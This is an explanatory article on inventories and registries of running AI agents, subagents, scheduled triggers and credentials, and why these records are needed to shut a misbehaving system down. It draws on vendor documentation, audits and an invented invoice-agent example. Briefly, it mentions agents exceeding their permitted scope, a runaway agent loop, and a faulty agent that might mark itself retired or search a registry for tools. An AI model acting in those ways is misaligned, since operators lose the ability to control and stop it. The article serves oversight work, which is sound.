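# Registries and inventories of running AI tasks, scheduled jobs and deployed agents

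## What has to be on the list before an AI system can be stopped

An inventory of AI agents lists the AI systems an organisation is using, the jobs those systems have started, the jobs still waiting for a date or an event, and the accounts and machines they all use. Companies keep these inventories to control costs, satisfy auditors and be able to switch things off. Switching things off requires the most accurate inventory. One that is nine-tenths right can be good enough for accounting, but not for shutting down a misbehaving system, because one forgotten job can start it again.

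An inventory can come from any source, such as a spreadsheet, a search or somebody's memory. A registry is a specific system where people or programs enter each item and other people and programs look it up.

IT departments have kept lists of computers and software for decades, but agents fit badly into those lists because an agent, unlike a computer, can create more things that need listing. During an ordinary task, it can start other agents, schedule work for later and leave programs running, without anyone deciding that the list should grow.

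### Agents, runs and subagents

An agent is an AI model connected to tools, which takes several steps towards a goal without a person approving each one. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework written for the Australian government, describes a loop in which the agent plans, acts, observes the outcome and repeats. The model does the planning, and a surrounding program, the harness, turns the model's output into actions, such as running a command or sending an email, and feeds the results back in. Most companies use a model that runs on a provider's servers and serves many other customers too, so they cannot stop an agent by switching off the model, but they can shut down the harness.

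Reid and colleagues do not count a system without this loop as an agent. Their definition excludes a script that sends a model one prompt every night and emails the answer to the sales team. The script still belongs on the list if it is part of the system someone may want to stop.

A run is one execution of an agent, from start to end. An agent that checks a mailbox every hour is one agent with 24 runs a day, so whether it is "off" depends on whether the question is about the agent or a single run. According to Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, part of the manual for the coding agent Claude Code, a finished subagent that gets more work begins a new run under its old identifier. An item listed as finished yesterday can therefore be running today.

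A subagent is an agent started by another agent to do part of its work. In Claude Code, each subagent works in its own context (the text the model has in view) and returns a summary to the agent that started it. Subagents run in the background by default and can start other subagents, down to five levels below the main conversation. If the main conversation and every subagent above the fifth level each started three subagents, there would be 363 in total. *Using the NANDA Index Architecture in Practice* (2025), a paper on registries for agents, describes an agent as software able to start actions, migrate or spawn helpers without continuous human supervision. Spawning and migration change how many agents there are to list and where they are.

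### Why ending the visible process is not enough

A process is a running program, which the operating system tracks by number. A person usually sees an agent as a window or as one line in a table of processes, and the natural way to stop the agent is to close the window or kill the process.

Closing the window may not stop an AI system. Anthropic's *agent view* lets a user watch several Claude Code sessions on one screen, and a session sent to work from there keeps running after the user closes the screen. Killing the process is better, but it may have started child processes, which on Linux do not end when their parent does. The kernel assigns them to another running process, according to the Linux man-pages' *PR_SET_CHILD_SUBREAPER(2const)* (2024). Such a child is called an orphan, a term that also covers accounts and resources whose owner or parent is gone.

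Whether stopping an agent also stops the processes it started depends on the set-up. Many Linux machines start and stop services through a program called systemd, which by default ends every process in a service's group when it stops the service. An administrator can change that setting so that only the main process ends, but systemd's developers advise against it because the other processes can then "remain running even while their service is considered stopped". An agent that somebody started by hand from a terminal may not be a service.

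In a bug report titled *Agent shell commands survive after Cursor closes*, a user of Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, describes four test processes that the agent had started and that were still running after its session ended. They had been running for between 19 and more than 25 hours, each using about 100% of a processor. Vaughan (2026), in *The Subagent Resource Leak Problem*, relays a worse case from a user of OpenAI's coding agent Codex, who counted 1,537 orphaned helper processes and 1,319 leftover processes of Codex itself. Together they used about 37 GB of the machine's 64 GB of memory. These are individual users' complaints about particular versions, so they show that agents can leave processes running but not how often this happens.

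An agent that was deliberately stopped may start again. According to Anthropic, if the main agent in Claude Code stops a subagent, the subagent resumes automatically when it receives another message. If the user stopped it, the sender gets a refusal, and the subagent stays stopped until the user resumes it.

### Four kinds of thing to list

Most people think first of what is running now: the main agent, its subagents, and any ordinary programs they launched. Each of these appears in a process table, but only on the machine where it runs.

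A list of running processes does not show what can start later. A trigger is anything that can start a run later, such as a schedule, a timer, a queued message, a subscription, or a webhook (a web address that another service calls when something happens). A waiting trigger need not have its own process. For example, Anthropic offers saved agent jobs called routines, which start at a set time, on a call to a web address, or on an event at the code-hosting site GitHub. They run on Anthropic's machines, even when the user's laptop is closed. One routine can have all three kinds of trigger, so if someone deletes only the schedule, a web call or a GitHub event may still start it.

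Agents can also set triggers themselves. Anthropic's *scheduled tasks* describes a Claude Code mode in which the agent, after each round of work, picks a delay of between one minute and one hour until the next. Recurring tasks of this sort expire after seven days. The stated purpose is to limit how long a forgotten loop can run.

The list also needs to include the system's non-human identities, which are the accounts, keys and tokens that software uses to prove who it is. Ending a process does not cancel its key, and any other program with a copy can keep using it, often from a different machine. Sometimes the system has no separate account, and an investigator looking for one will find an employee's account instead. According to Anthropic, a routine acts through the accounts of the person who made it, so its code changes carry that person's GitHub name and its Slack messages go out through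 their linked account.

Lastly, the list has to include the machines and storage the system runs on. Storage matters because it often holds what is needed to start the system again. The agent program OpenClaw saves its scheduled jobs to disk so that a restart does not lose them, according to OpenClaw's *Cron jobs (Gateway scheduler)*. Claude Code keeps the transcripts of its subagents for 30 days by default, and a user who reopens the session can resume a subagent from where it left off.

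### An invented example: the invoice agent

A hypothetical company uses an agent to read the invoices that suppliers email, compare them with the orders, and enter the payments in the accounting system. A coordinating process takes a batch of invoices and starts three subagents, which divide the batch between them. A job runs at 02:00 each night to process any invoices left over from the day. The email provider holds a subscription to the invoice mailbox and sends a notification whenever a message arrives. The whole system uses one service account with two API keys (secret strings that a program presents to another service), one of which somebody created for a test and never revoked. It runs on a virtual machine (a rented computer simulated in software) with a disk attached.

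At 15:40 the accounting system fails to respond for one invoice, so the coordinator queues a retry for six hours later. At 16:00 a clerk notices that the agent is entering wrong amounts. A technician finds and kills the coordinating process, and the agent's status page stops showing activity.

The system had twelve parts, counting each subagent and key separately, and the technician has removed one. Any of the three triggers starts a new coordinator if none is running.

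| Part | Kind | After the technician kills the coordinator |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinating process | Running now | Gone |
| Three subagents | Running now | Carry on with the batch as orphans, unless the set-up ends the whole group |
| Nightly job | Can start later | Starts a new coordinator at 02:00 |
| Retry | Can start later | Starts a new coordinator at 21:40 |
| Mailbox subscription | Can start later | Starts a new coordinator when the next email arrives |
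| Service account | Runs with | Still valid |
| Two API keys | Runs with | Both still work |
| Virtual machine | Runs on | Still on, still costing money |
| Disk | Runs on | Still holds the invoices, the settings and the nightly schedule |

The subagents may keep entering wrong amounts until the batch ends. After that, the system stays off until a supplier sends an invoice, which could happen within minutes on a weekday afternoon.

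Switching off the whole machine is a much better option, because it ends the coordinator and the subagents together and prevents the nightly job from running while the machine is down. But the email provider still sends notifications, the retry stays in its queue, and both keys still give access to the accounting system from any other computer. The schedule also remains on the disk, so if a colleague turns the machine on next month to fetch an old file and leaves it on overnight, the agent will start again at 02:00.

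### Existence, accuracy and completeness

Suppose the technician did have a list, but it included only nine of the twelve parts and left out the retry, the mailbox subscription and the test key. People who ask whether such a list is good may mean any of three things, and the answers differ.

People who consult a registry may want to know whether it lists a particular item, such as a nightly job. They can find out in seconds by looking it up.

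Readers of the list may want to know whether an entry is correct, such as whether the job still runs at 02:00 and whether its named owner still works there. Checking this takes more effort, but the entry gives the technician a place to look. These errors occur in software as well as in spreadsheets. Anthropic acknowledges that before version 2.1.205 of Claude Code, a subagent that resumed work after failing or finishing was still listed as failed or finished in the task list while it ran.

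Or they may want to know whether anything is missing. This is completeness, and here the list gives no help, because a missing item has no line to check. The difficulty is easy to see in the arithmetic. Coverage is the share of things that exist which are on the list:

coverage = (things that exist and are on the list) ÷ (all things that exist)

The technician can work out the top of this fraction by checking each entry on her list, but more careful checking cannot give her the bottom. She finds all nine listed parts where they should be, so her list is 100% accurate. Its coverage is 9 ÷ 12, or 75%, but she cannot calculate that because she does not know the system has twelve parts. If it had twenty, coverage would be 45%, and her checks would have had the same results.

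To learn anything about it, she needs a second source that does not derive from the list. In the Cursor user's case, the editor's terminal panel showed none of the four runaway processes. The user found them by inspecting the operating system's processes.

A second source also has gaps. The process table on the virtual machine would show an unlisted subagent but not the mailbox subscription, which exists only at the email provider. Routines belong to one person's account and are not shared with teammates, so every member of a team could have a complete list of their own routines while the team has no combined list. A search that finds nothing new may only have covered the same places as before. Even large, well-staffed organisations can miss things. During its July 2026 clean-up, OpenAI had reports by July 23 that all workloads of one model family were shut down, but on July 29 it shut down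 one more low-traffic checkpoint (a saved version of the model) that had since been discovered.

IBM, which sells software for managing agents, cites research by its own institute that found only 18% of organisations maintain a current and complete inventory of their AI agents. The true share is probably lower, because a company can check whether the entries in its inventory are current, but that check won't reveal agents missing from the list. Companies with accurate lists also have the least reason to suspect a gap.

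## Why inventories fall out of date

Even if the technician finds all twelve parts of the invoice agent and describes each one correctly, some of her list will be wrong within a few months. Drift is the growing difference between a list and what exists, and most of it comes from ordinary work. People start things without entering them, change things without updating the entries, and move to other jobs without switching off what they built.

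### New, changed and abandoned

An IT department usually learns about new software when somebody buys or installs it, but people often deploy agents without doing either. *The Shadow AI Agent Problem in Enterprise Environments*, by the Cloud Security Alliance (an industry association), lists other ways agents enter a company: a plugin, a no-code workflow, a feature that someone switches on in a web application, or a quick script that ends up with access to several systems. Even a diligent company could struggle to record them all. IBM quotes a forecast by the research firm Gartner that the average Fortune 500 company will use more than 150,000 agents by 2028. At ten minutes per agent, listing them all once would take 25,000 hours, or more than twelve people's work for a year.

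The person who changes a system is often not the person who has to update its inventory entry. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, makes the owner of each AI use responsible for keeping its entry in the agency's AI inventory current. In March 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, published an audit of that inventory. The officials responsible for one translation tool told GAO that nobody had consulted them about cancelling the tool's contract.

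Entries also become outdated when people change jobs. In TechTarget's *The AI agent governance gap*, David Baum, whose company Roval sells agent governance software, describes developers who build an agent to do part of their work, then move to another job and forget to turn it off. The orphaned agent keeps running, and its inventory entry, if it ever had one, lists an owner who can no longer answer for it.

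Inventories can fall out of date even when no one is careless, because the person who must update the list gains almost nothing from doing so. Two units of the IRS had each built a tool to analyse the same tax form. Officials behind one of the tools told GAO that they might have avoided the work if they had known about the other sooner. An entry by the first unit might have saved the second months of work, but it would not have helped the first. Listing a tool can also have disadvantages for its owner. IRS criminal investigators said they might have left tools out because listing them would have revealed too much to people outside law enforcement.

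### How fast a list goes wrong

A company that does not trust its staff to register every task, job and agent can search for the unregistered ones itself. This is called discovery, and it usually relies on a program that scans at fixed intervals. The program cannot find anything that starts and ends between two scans, so it is more likely to miss whatever runs only briefly.

Let T be the time between scans and τ (tau) the average lifetime of an item. Assume that lifetimes are exponential, meaning that an item's chance of ending in the next minute does not depend on how long it has already run. The chance that it survives for a time s is then e^(−s/τ). A new item may appear at any point between two scans, so it has to survive for anything from zero to T before the next one. Averaging the survival chance over that range gives:

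chance that the next scan finds it = (τ/T)(1 − e^(−T/τ))

If subagents last ten minutes on average and a scan runs every 24 hours, τ/T is 10/1,440 and the bracket is almost exactly 1, so the chance that a scan finds a given subagent is about 0.7%. If the company starts 1,000 such subagents in a day, a perfect scan at midnight finds about seven.

| Average lifetime | Hourly scan | Daily scan | Weekly scan |
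|---|---|---|---|
| Ten minutes (a subagent) | 17% | 0.7% | 0.1% |
| Eight hours (a long run) | 94% | 32% | 5% |
| 30 days (a test machine) | 99.9% | 98% | 89% |
| Three years (a server) | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 99.7% |

The exponential assumption has little effect on the top row. If every subagent lasted exactly ten minutes, the chance would be 10/1,440, still 0.7%. The company would have to scan about every 16 minutes to find half of the ten-minute subagents, and about every minute to find 95% of them.

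If items start at a steady rate, the same formula also gives the share of items running at a random moment that the latest scan lists. Someone who has to stop a system at 16:00 and opens last night's scan will find fewer than one in a hundred of the ten-minute subagents now running listed there. They need to run a new search and find out what keeps starting the subagents. For items this short-lived, listing whatever can start them is more useful than listing the items.

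Entries for longer-lived things go wrong too, through changes rather than disappearance. If a share p of the correct entries goes wrong each month and nobody repairs them, then after n months:

share of entries still right = (1 − p)^n

If 3% of the correct entries go out of date each month, a figure chosen only for illustration, about 69% of an initially accurate list is still correct after one year (0.97^12) and 48% after two. A full clean-up every January would make every entry correct again, but on average over the year only 84% of entries would be correct.

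An auditor might accept a list with 70% of its entries correct, but the technician needs all twelve to be correct at once. If entries go wrong independently, the chance of that is 69% after one month and about 1% (0.69^12) after a year. Real errors tend to cluster, since one departing employee can make several entries wrong together. This makes a fully correct list somewhat more likely than 1% after a year, but it also means that a list with any errors tends to have several.

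### What IT departments learned from computers

The history of IT asset management shows that organizations have been much worse at counting their computers than companies that sell agent inventories sometimes suggest. Florian Douetteau, who runs the software company Dataiku, says, for example, that if you ask a bank how many servers it has, "you get an answer to the decimal", according to Help Net Security's *Dataiku Agent Management reveals unmonitored AI agents*.

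Large organisations have tried for decades to keep a configuration management database, or CMDB. It records each server, program and database and how they depend on one another, so that staff can see what will fail if they switch one off. That works only if staff record every change, and an engineer who repairs a server at three in the morning may not do so. Scanning tools can record the machines and the software on them, but not who is responsible for a server or whether the business still needs it, so people have to maintain those fields by hand. According to Baum, agents make the problem worse, because an agent that runs as a scheduled function inside a web application never appears in the database.

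Inventories also miss shadow IT, the technology that employees use without the IT department's knowledge or approval. IBM reports a warning from Gartner that companies that block or restrict agents tempt employees to use unapproved AI tools, so the IT department knows even less than before.

The CIS Controls, a widely used set of security measures from the non-profit Center for Internet Security, begin with an inventory of devices (Control 1) and an inventory of software (Control 2). Under Version 8, organisations should review both lists at least twice a year and deal with unauthorised devices every week. Those with more than basic resources should also run a discovery tool every day.

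The US government went further with its own civilian agencies in October 2022, when the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued Binding Operational Directive 23-01. The directive required agencies to run automated discovery of their networked devices every seven days, starting in April 2023, and to check those devices for known weaknesses every 14 days. Weekly discovery suits servers, as the bottom row of the table shows. But CISA excluded two of the places where agents are most likely to be: web applications run by other companies, and short-lived things such as containers (small packaged programs that may run for seconds).

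### Equifax and Log4j

Equifax, an American credit bureau, learned in March 2017 of a serious flaw in Apache Struts, a free toolkit for building websites. The company emailed its system administrators, telling them to install the patch. But the mailing list was out of date, and the people responsible for the online dispute portal never received the message, according to a GAO passage quoted in eSecurity Planet's *The IT Security Mistakes that Led to the Equifax Breach*. Equifax also scanned its systems for the flaw but missed it.

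GAO's *Data Protection* (2018) recounts that attackers got in through the portal and took personal data on about 145 million people. An expired certificate had stopped Equifax from inspecting encrypted traffic, so months passed before anyone noticed the attack. It ended when Equifax took the portal offline, according to the House Oversight Committee's *Equifax Report* (2018).

Equifax had the second source that the technician lacked, but its email and its scan both missed the same system. The email relied on a correct list of recipients, and the scan had to look in the right place. An internal audit in 2015 had already found that the company had no comprehensive inventory of its IT. A better inventory would not have installed the patch, but it would have given someone a reason to ask why there was no response for the dispute portal.

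In December 2021 researchers disclosed a flaw in Log4j, a free component that Java programs use to write their logs. An attacker could take over a program by getting it to log a specially written line of text. Companies could fix a copy of Log4j fairly easily once they found it, but many copies were inside other components of products they had bought. In July 2022 the Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and industry experts, reported in its *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* that nobody had a comprehensive list of where Log4j was in use. One cabinet department had spent 33,000 hours on its response, about a year's work for 16 people. The Board expected vulnerable copies to remain for perhaps a decade or longer. Organisations that already knew where they used Log4j responded best, but few organisations could respond that way at the speed required.

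A company with a perfect list of its applications could still have failed here, because the list did not show what each application contained. Agents pose the same problem. Baum says a single web application may contain three, five or ten AI features, each behaving as an agent, and that suppliers switch many of them on by default.

### The US government's lists of its own AI

US agencies have had to list their uses of AI since an executive order of December 2020. These lists cover uses rather than running agents, but outsiders have audited them more closely than any company's, and they show inventories falling out of date.

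For fiscal year 2022, 20 of 23 agencies listed about 1,200 uses of AI, and GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) found faults in 15 of the 20 lists. Agencies had left the stage of development blank for 346 uses. Nine had included 277 research projects that the rules excluded, and the State Department later removed 15 entries because they were not AI. GAO judged the other five lists comprehensive because they gave the required information for each use they reported, which does not show that they reported every use.

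The Small Business Administration (SBA) reported no AI use for that year, although it had used AI since at least 2021, when it deployed a machine-learning tool against fraud in pandemic loans, according to FedScoop's *SBA behind the eightball on AI use case reporting, GAO finds*. The agency published its first inventory in March 2026. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), its officials could not explain why it had not published earlier ones and blamed missing documentation and staff turnover. The agency's inspector general has since asked it to classify its riskier uses better, as Bracken (2026) reports in *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game*.

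Government-wide totals have risen quickly, partly because what agencies report has changed. FedScoop's *The US government's annual tally of AI uses is on its way* gives roughly 700 uses for 2023 and 2,133 for 2024, and the 2025 total is about 3,600. NASA listed 390 uses for 2022, 18 for 2024 and 425 for 2025. In FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*, a NASA spokeswoman attributed the latest jump to new reporting requirements and said the agency's actual use had not changed much.

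Sources disagree about how many AI uses were on the 2024 federal list. Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government more than* (2026) counts 1,757 and so reports growth of 105%, while others report about 70%. The 1,757 figure may be an earlier count. Some agencies also fail to give each use a permanent identifier. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) could match more than 1,000 uses between the 2024 and 2025 lists by agency and name, roughly half of the 2024 total. The others may have ended, changed their names or been dropped by mistake, and readers can't tell which from the lists.

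GAO's audit of the IRS found AI that the agency was using but had not listed in its inventory. The IRS had hired a company called ID.me to verify taxpayers' identities, and officials said they did not know that the company used AI. Several tools used by criminal investigators were also missing. Staff who owned unlisted tools knew about the inventory but did not realise that it applied to AI bought from contractors. As of May 2025, the agency had not reviewed its existing contracts for AI, and thousands of contract documents remained unexamined.

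The auditors also found at least one fault in 62 of the entries that did exist. The IRS had suspended its quality reviews in early 2025 after staff cuts, and the team in charge had begun accepting entries with little more than a name, a contact and a business unit. IRS officials argued that a partial entry was better than none, while GAO wants the agency to require key fields from the start. A longer form produces better entries but gives busy people another reason not to fill it in. For stopping a system, the officials have the stronger argument, because even a bare entry gives the technician somebody to call.

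### What surveys of companies can show

No one audits private companies' agent inventories in this way, so the available figures come from surveys. IBM gives neither the sample size nor the question wording behind its 18% figure for complete inventories. Help Net Security attributes what appears to be the same figure to IBM research called "AI in Motion" and applies it to "AI systems", a wider category than agents. IBM (2026) also surveyed 2,000 senior technology executives between January and April, and 70% of them said teams were deploying technology faster than the IT department could track it, according to IT-Online. The 70% figure reflects opinions about the speed of deployment, so it can't show how many agents are missing from inventories.

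The Cloud Security Alliance (2026) published the most relevant survey in April, based on 418 online responses from IT and security professionals in January. Of the respondents, 82% said their organisations had discovered previously unknown agents in the past year, and 41% said this had happened more than once. The agents turned up most often in internal automation and scripting environments (51%) and on language-model platforms (47%). Token Security, which sells software for discovering agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questionnaire.

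In the Alliance's survey, 82% of enterprises reported discovering agents they hadn't known about. The Alliance's headline is that these enterprises "have" unknown agents, but an agent is no longer unknown to a company that has discovered it. A company that never searches would have nothing to report, so the high figure may partly reflect good searching. The Alliance contrasts this figure with the 68% of respondents who were highly confident in their visibility. If both figures cover all respondents, at least half were highly confident and had also found unknown agents. Their confidence may be misplaced, or they may be confident because their searches work.

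Two other Alliance surveys cover related problems. *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026), commissioned by the security company Zenity, found that 53% of organisations had seen agents exceed their permitted scope. Zenity puts the sample at 445 professionals. In *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026), 68% said they could not clearly tell an agent's activity from a person's. This affects inventories indirectly, because a company in that position will have trouble finding agents by watching what its accounts do.

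Surveys of this kind cannot measure coverage, because respondents can report only the agents they know about. The percentages also count organisations rather than agents, so a company that has overlooked one agent in 10,000 counts the same as one that has overlooked most of them. Measuring coverage would require somebody to search independently for agents at a sample of companies and compare the results with the companies' lists.

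In the April survey, only 21% of respondents had a formal process for decommissioning agents. Respondents can answer questions about their own procedures more reliably, because a security manager can know whether such a process exists without knowing how many agents need to be decommissioned.

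## What a registry entry must record

Even if the company had recorded its invoice agent correctly in a registry, the entry might have been useless to the technician at 16:00. It could have described the agent in general without identifying the particular runs that were entering wrong amounts.

A catalogue lists agent definitions, which describe what could run. A typical entry gives an agent's name, purpose, version and address. A run record lists what is running now, and to be useful for stopping agents, it also has to cover the triggers that will start more runs. One catalogue entry can stand for thousands of runs. If the invoice agent handles 20 batches a day on 250 working days, and its nightly job runs all 365 nights, the coordinator runs 5,365 times a year. Each of those runs starts three subagents, making 21,460 runs under that one entry.

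A developer can update a catalogue entry by hand when releasing a new version. But 21,460 runs are too many to enter by hand, so the software that starts them has to record them.

### When the catalogue is all there is

AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, runs agents for its customers through a service called AgentCore. According to AWS's *Stop a running session*, the stop command needs both the agent's identifier and the ID of the session, AWS's word for a run. A catalogue supplies only the agent's identifier. AWS advises customers to track active sessions in their own applications, and its sample code keeps the session IDs in the memory of the program that started them. Anyone who kills that program before stopping its sessions, as the technician did, loses the list of IDs.

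In *Runaway Agent Issue*, a complaint posted on GitHub, an AWS customer describes an agent that got stuck in a loop for about 58 minutes and spent $72.67. The customer could find no command that listed running sessions. AWS's *ListSessions* command lists sessions in an agent's stored memory instead. The stop command returned an error that the session did not exist or had already ended, while the agent kept calling the model. The customer broke the loop by withdrawing the agent's permission to use the model, which also broke every other session with the same permissions. This is one person's account, and AWS may have changed the service since.

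Other providers do offer a list of runs. Anthropic's *List Sessions* documents a command that returns each session on the company's hosted agent service, with its ID and the agent definition it used. An operator who finds a faulty agent can therefore look up its runs.

### Ten fields

| Field | Entry for the invoice agent | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Unique ID | One for the agent and one for each run | Two people stop the same run and leave another going |
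| Owner and deputy | A finance manager and a colleague | Nobody can say whether a sudden stop is safe |
| Parent | The coordinator that started each subagent | The subagents look like unrelated programs |
| Model and version | The exact model and the release of the harness | If one version is faulty, the company must stop everything or guess |
| Place of execution | The virtual machine | The technician knows what to stop but not where |
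| Credentials | The service account and the names of both keys | The forgotten test key still works |
| Triggers | Nightly job, retry, mailbox subscription | The agent starts again |
| Expected end | 30 minutes after each batch starts | A stuck run looks like a slow one |
| How to stop it | Triggers first, then the machine, then the keys | The technician kills the coordinator and goes home |
| Last confirmed | Time of the latest check | An entry for a dead run looks the same as one for a live run |

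Some of these fields describe the agent and others describe a single run. The owner rarely changes between runs, but the expected end does. Platform limits are a poor substitute for recording the expected end. A nine-hour session on AWS used to be suspicious because standard sessions could last at most eight hours, but Tarre (2026) reports in *Amazon launches runtime instances for Bedrock agents* that a newer option allows sessions of up to 14 days.

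The credentials field should record the names of keys, never the keys themselves, and note who else uses them. In the runaway case, such a note would have shown in advance which other sessions would fail.

"Last confirmed" is easy to confuse with the date of the last edit. AWS's *RegistryRecordSummary*, which lists the fields AWS returns for each registry entry, includes the time of the entry's latest update. An entry that nobody has edited for a year could describe an agent that is still running or one that ended eleven months ago. Microsoft's reference design for an agent registry includes a monitor that checks whether registered agents are running. If the registry is used to stop agents, a failed check should change the entry to "unknown" rather than "stopped", since an agent that has lost its connection to the monitor may still be working.

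### From proposed to retired

An entry in AWS Agent Registry starts as a draft, waits for approval, and is then approved or rejected. It may later be deprecated. AWS's *Concepts and terminology* assigns these steps to different roles. A publisher, usually the developer who built the agent, drafts and submits the entry. A curator approves or rejects it, and deprecates it when the agent is shut down, has known faults or is replaced by a newer version. An administrator can do all of these things.

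These states describe the entry, not the agent itself. Publishers submit entries for things they have already built, so an agent whose entry was rejected can still be running. Ordinary users see only approved entries. A technician with ordinary search rights would therefore miss agents that a curator had rejected or deprecated because of faults, which are the ones she is most likely to be looking for.

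A registry for stopping things needs states that describe the agent. For the invoice agent, these could be proposed, approved, active, suspended and retired:

- The developer proposes the agent and somebody else approves it.
- The software that starts runs changes the state to active at the first run.
- Anyone on duty can suspend the agent, because a mistaken suspension costs a few late payments and waiting for the owner may cost more. Only the owner or deputy can reactivate it.
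- Someone other than the owner marks it as retired, after checking that every run, trigger and key has gone.

An agent should not have permission to edit its own entry, because a faulty agent could mark itself as retired. Entries for retired agents should stay in the registry so that anyone who later finds a leftover key can see where it came from. AWS's automatic system instead removes an entry when someone deletes the agent.

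### What the existing registries are for

AWS (2026) announced the general release of its registry on August 31, promising that teams could find existing capabilities "instead of rebuilding from scratch". Google Cloud also lists redundant work among the problems its Agent Registry addresses. A catalogue is well suited to preventing duplicate work, and might have kept the two IRS units from each building a tool for the same tax form.

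Hiding or removing an agent's registry entry does not necessarily stop the agent. According to Caylent's *Agent discovery at runtime with AWS Agent Registry*, an AWS customer who finds an agent in the registry connects to it by a separate route. Hiding the entry therefore does not disconnect anyone who already uses the agent. Google Cloud explains that removing an entry from its registry also leaves the agent in place.

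Both companies can fill in entries automatically, which prevents some of the drift that occurs when people are too busy to update them. The AWS version searches all of a customer's accounts, but it finds only agents hosted on AgentCore and the gateways that connect agents to tools. Somebody would have to enter the invoice agent by hand, because it runs on an ordinary virtual machine. When an account leaves the customer's organisation, AWS removes all of the account's detected entries, even though its agents may still be running. If a curator deprecates a detected entry, AWS stops updating it.

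Google Cloud's automatic registration covers one project (a container for cloud resources), and on two of its general-purpose services developers must add a label or a setting when they deploy an agent, according to *Use automatic registration for agents*. Otherwise, the service treats the agent as ordinary software. If an agent does not follow A2A, an open protocol that agents use to find and talk to one another, Google lists it but cannot automatically record its address or identity.

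In Google Cloud's *Manage agents*, the list of agents shows a name, identifier, type, description, version, runtime and location. That covers three or four of the ten fields and includes neither an owner nor a trigger. The registry can still help in an emergency because, according to Google Cloud, other Google services can refer to its identifiers in their access rules. An administrator who knows an agent's identifier may therefore be able to cut off its access to data before anyone finds the machine it runs on.

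*Evolution of AI Agent Registry Solutions* (Singh, Ehtesham and colleagues, 2025) compares five other designs, including the four in the lower rows of this table. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting agents to tools.

| System | What an entry describes | Use to someone stopping a run |
|---|---|---|
| AWS Agent Registry | Agents, tools and skills | Gives the agent's identifier, but the session ID must come from elsewhere |
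| Google Agent Registry | Agents, tools, skills and outside addresses | Gives an identifier that access rules can block |
| Microsoft Entra Agent ID | Agents in a company's directory of identities | Access rules could cut an agent off |
| A2A agent card | One agent's skills, address and login methods | Shows where to reach the agent |
| MCP registry | Tool servers | Shows what a tool is, but not which agents are using it |
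| NANDA index | Signed facts about an agent | Helps to confirm which agent it is |

Entra Agent ID comes closest to providing a way to stop an agent, because it manages what the agent may access. But a blocked agent can keep running and costing money. A2A provides part of a run record by giving each task an ID and a status such as "submitted" or "working", but its agent card describes only the agent, not its tasks.

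Singh and colleagues assess the designs on security, authentication, scalability and maintenance. They ask how to revoke access when an agent loses its users' trust, but they do not include halting a run among their criteria. That is reasonable for a study of how agents find one another. A company could therefore adopt a highly rated registry and still have no list of what is running.

### What practitioners and researchers have asked for

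Elsayed and Jones (2026) interviewed ten AI governance practitioners and experts for *Agentic Explainability at Scale*. Nearly all wanted a registry showing which agents exist, who owns them, where they run and whether they are active. One said, "You have to start with a catalog, because the rest is very complex".

The interviewees also wanted a card for each agent, like a nutrition label, listing its owner, developer, risks, abilities, degree of autonomy and connections to tools and other agents. The card would also include evidence that the agent has only the access it needs, because agents usually run with all the permissions of whoever created them. It has no field for what triggers the agent or when it is expected to end. Interviewees worried about agents that keep giving themselves tasks, and one asked, "Where's the kill switch in the chain?" Elsayed and Jones treat the switch as a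 matter for live monitoring rather than for the card, but someone still has to record which switch stops which agent.

Elsayed and Jones also surveyed 370 executives. About 80% rated automatic safeguards that block agents when they break policy as critical or highly critical, and 76% said the same of audit trails. The case for an inventory rests on the ten interviews, which are too few to show how common that view is. Both researchers work for Credo AI, which sells AI governance software.

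Academic proposals have gone further towards identifying individual runs. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), by Alan Chan and colleagues, examines agent identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs. Their *IDs for AI Systems* (2024) proposes giving an ID to each instance of a system, such as a single chat session, and making information about that instance available to the people who deal with it. One aim is to help people find out whom to contact to shut down a malfunctioning system.

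If the coordinator had attached its run ID to every payment, the clerk could have seen in the accounting system which run entered each wrong amount. A payment with an unknown ID, or none, would also point to a run that nobody had listed in the registry.

The main weakness is that somebody has to attach the ID. A company has good reason to label its own agents, but an attacker does not, and someone running an agent at home may not bother. Banks, websites and other services could refuse agents without IDs, but they would first have to recognise them as agents. Detailed IDs also create a privacy problem, since an ID traceable to a responsible person can reveal what that person has been doing.

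### One registry or several

A single central registry gives the technician one place to search. It also needs a team to run it and a form that suits everyone, and the departments that know their agents best may resent filling it in. Federated registries, each run by a department or supplier and able to exchange entries, leave the details with the people who understand them. But somebody then has to keep track of all the registries, which is a smaller version of the original inventory problem.

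A product sold as a central registry can consist of several registries. AWS allows one automatically filled, organisation-wide registry per Region (its term for a geographical group of data centres), so a company with agents in four Regions needs four registries.

Federation also affects how much of the list is available when something breaks. If a company has 20 registries that fail independently and are each available 99% of the time, the chance that all 20 respond during an emergency is 0.99^20, or about 82%. A central registry with the same reliability responds 99% of the time, but when it fails the technician has no list at all, whereas the failure of one registry out of 20 hides only part of it.

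For stopping agents, the best compromise is probably a short central index backed by local registries. The index would hold each agent's ID, owner, stop instructions and a pointer to the local registry that lists its runs and triggers. It would change slowly enough for the company to keep a spare copy elsewhere. The local registries could record thousands of runs a day without sending each one to the central index.

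Distributed designs have no central registry. In the AGNTCY directory, which Singh and colleagues also describe, many registries can hold identical copies of an entry. The entry's identifier is computed from its contents, so nobody can alter an entry unnoticed, but any correction produces a new entry with a new identifier. This suits a description of an agent's skills much better than a field that changes every minute, such as "last confirmed".

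A good registry is also useful to an intruder. The ten fields would show which agents handle payments, where they run, which accounts they use and which triggers would restart them. The intruder could itself be an agent. AWS lets agents as well as people search its registry, so a misbehaving agent with access could look up other agents and tools to use.

Companies can reduce this danger by splitting the entry according to who needs each part. Colleagues looking for a tool to reuse need its purpose and address. Only the people who respond to emergencies need the credentials, triggers and stop instructions, and the registry should log each time someone reads them. Keeping no list would offer little protection, because an intruder with enough access can search for agents without a deadline, while the technician has to find them before the next supplier invoice arrives.

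## Finding cloud resources that nobody owns

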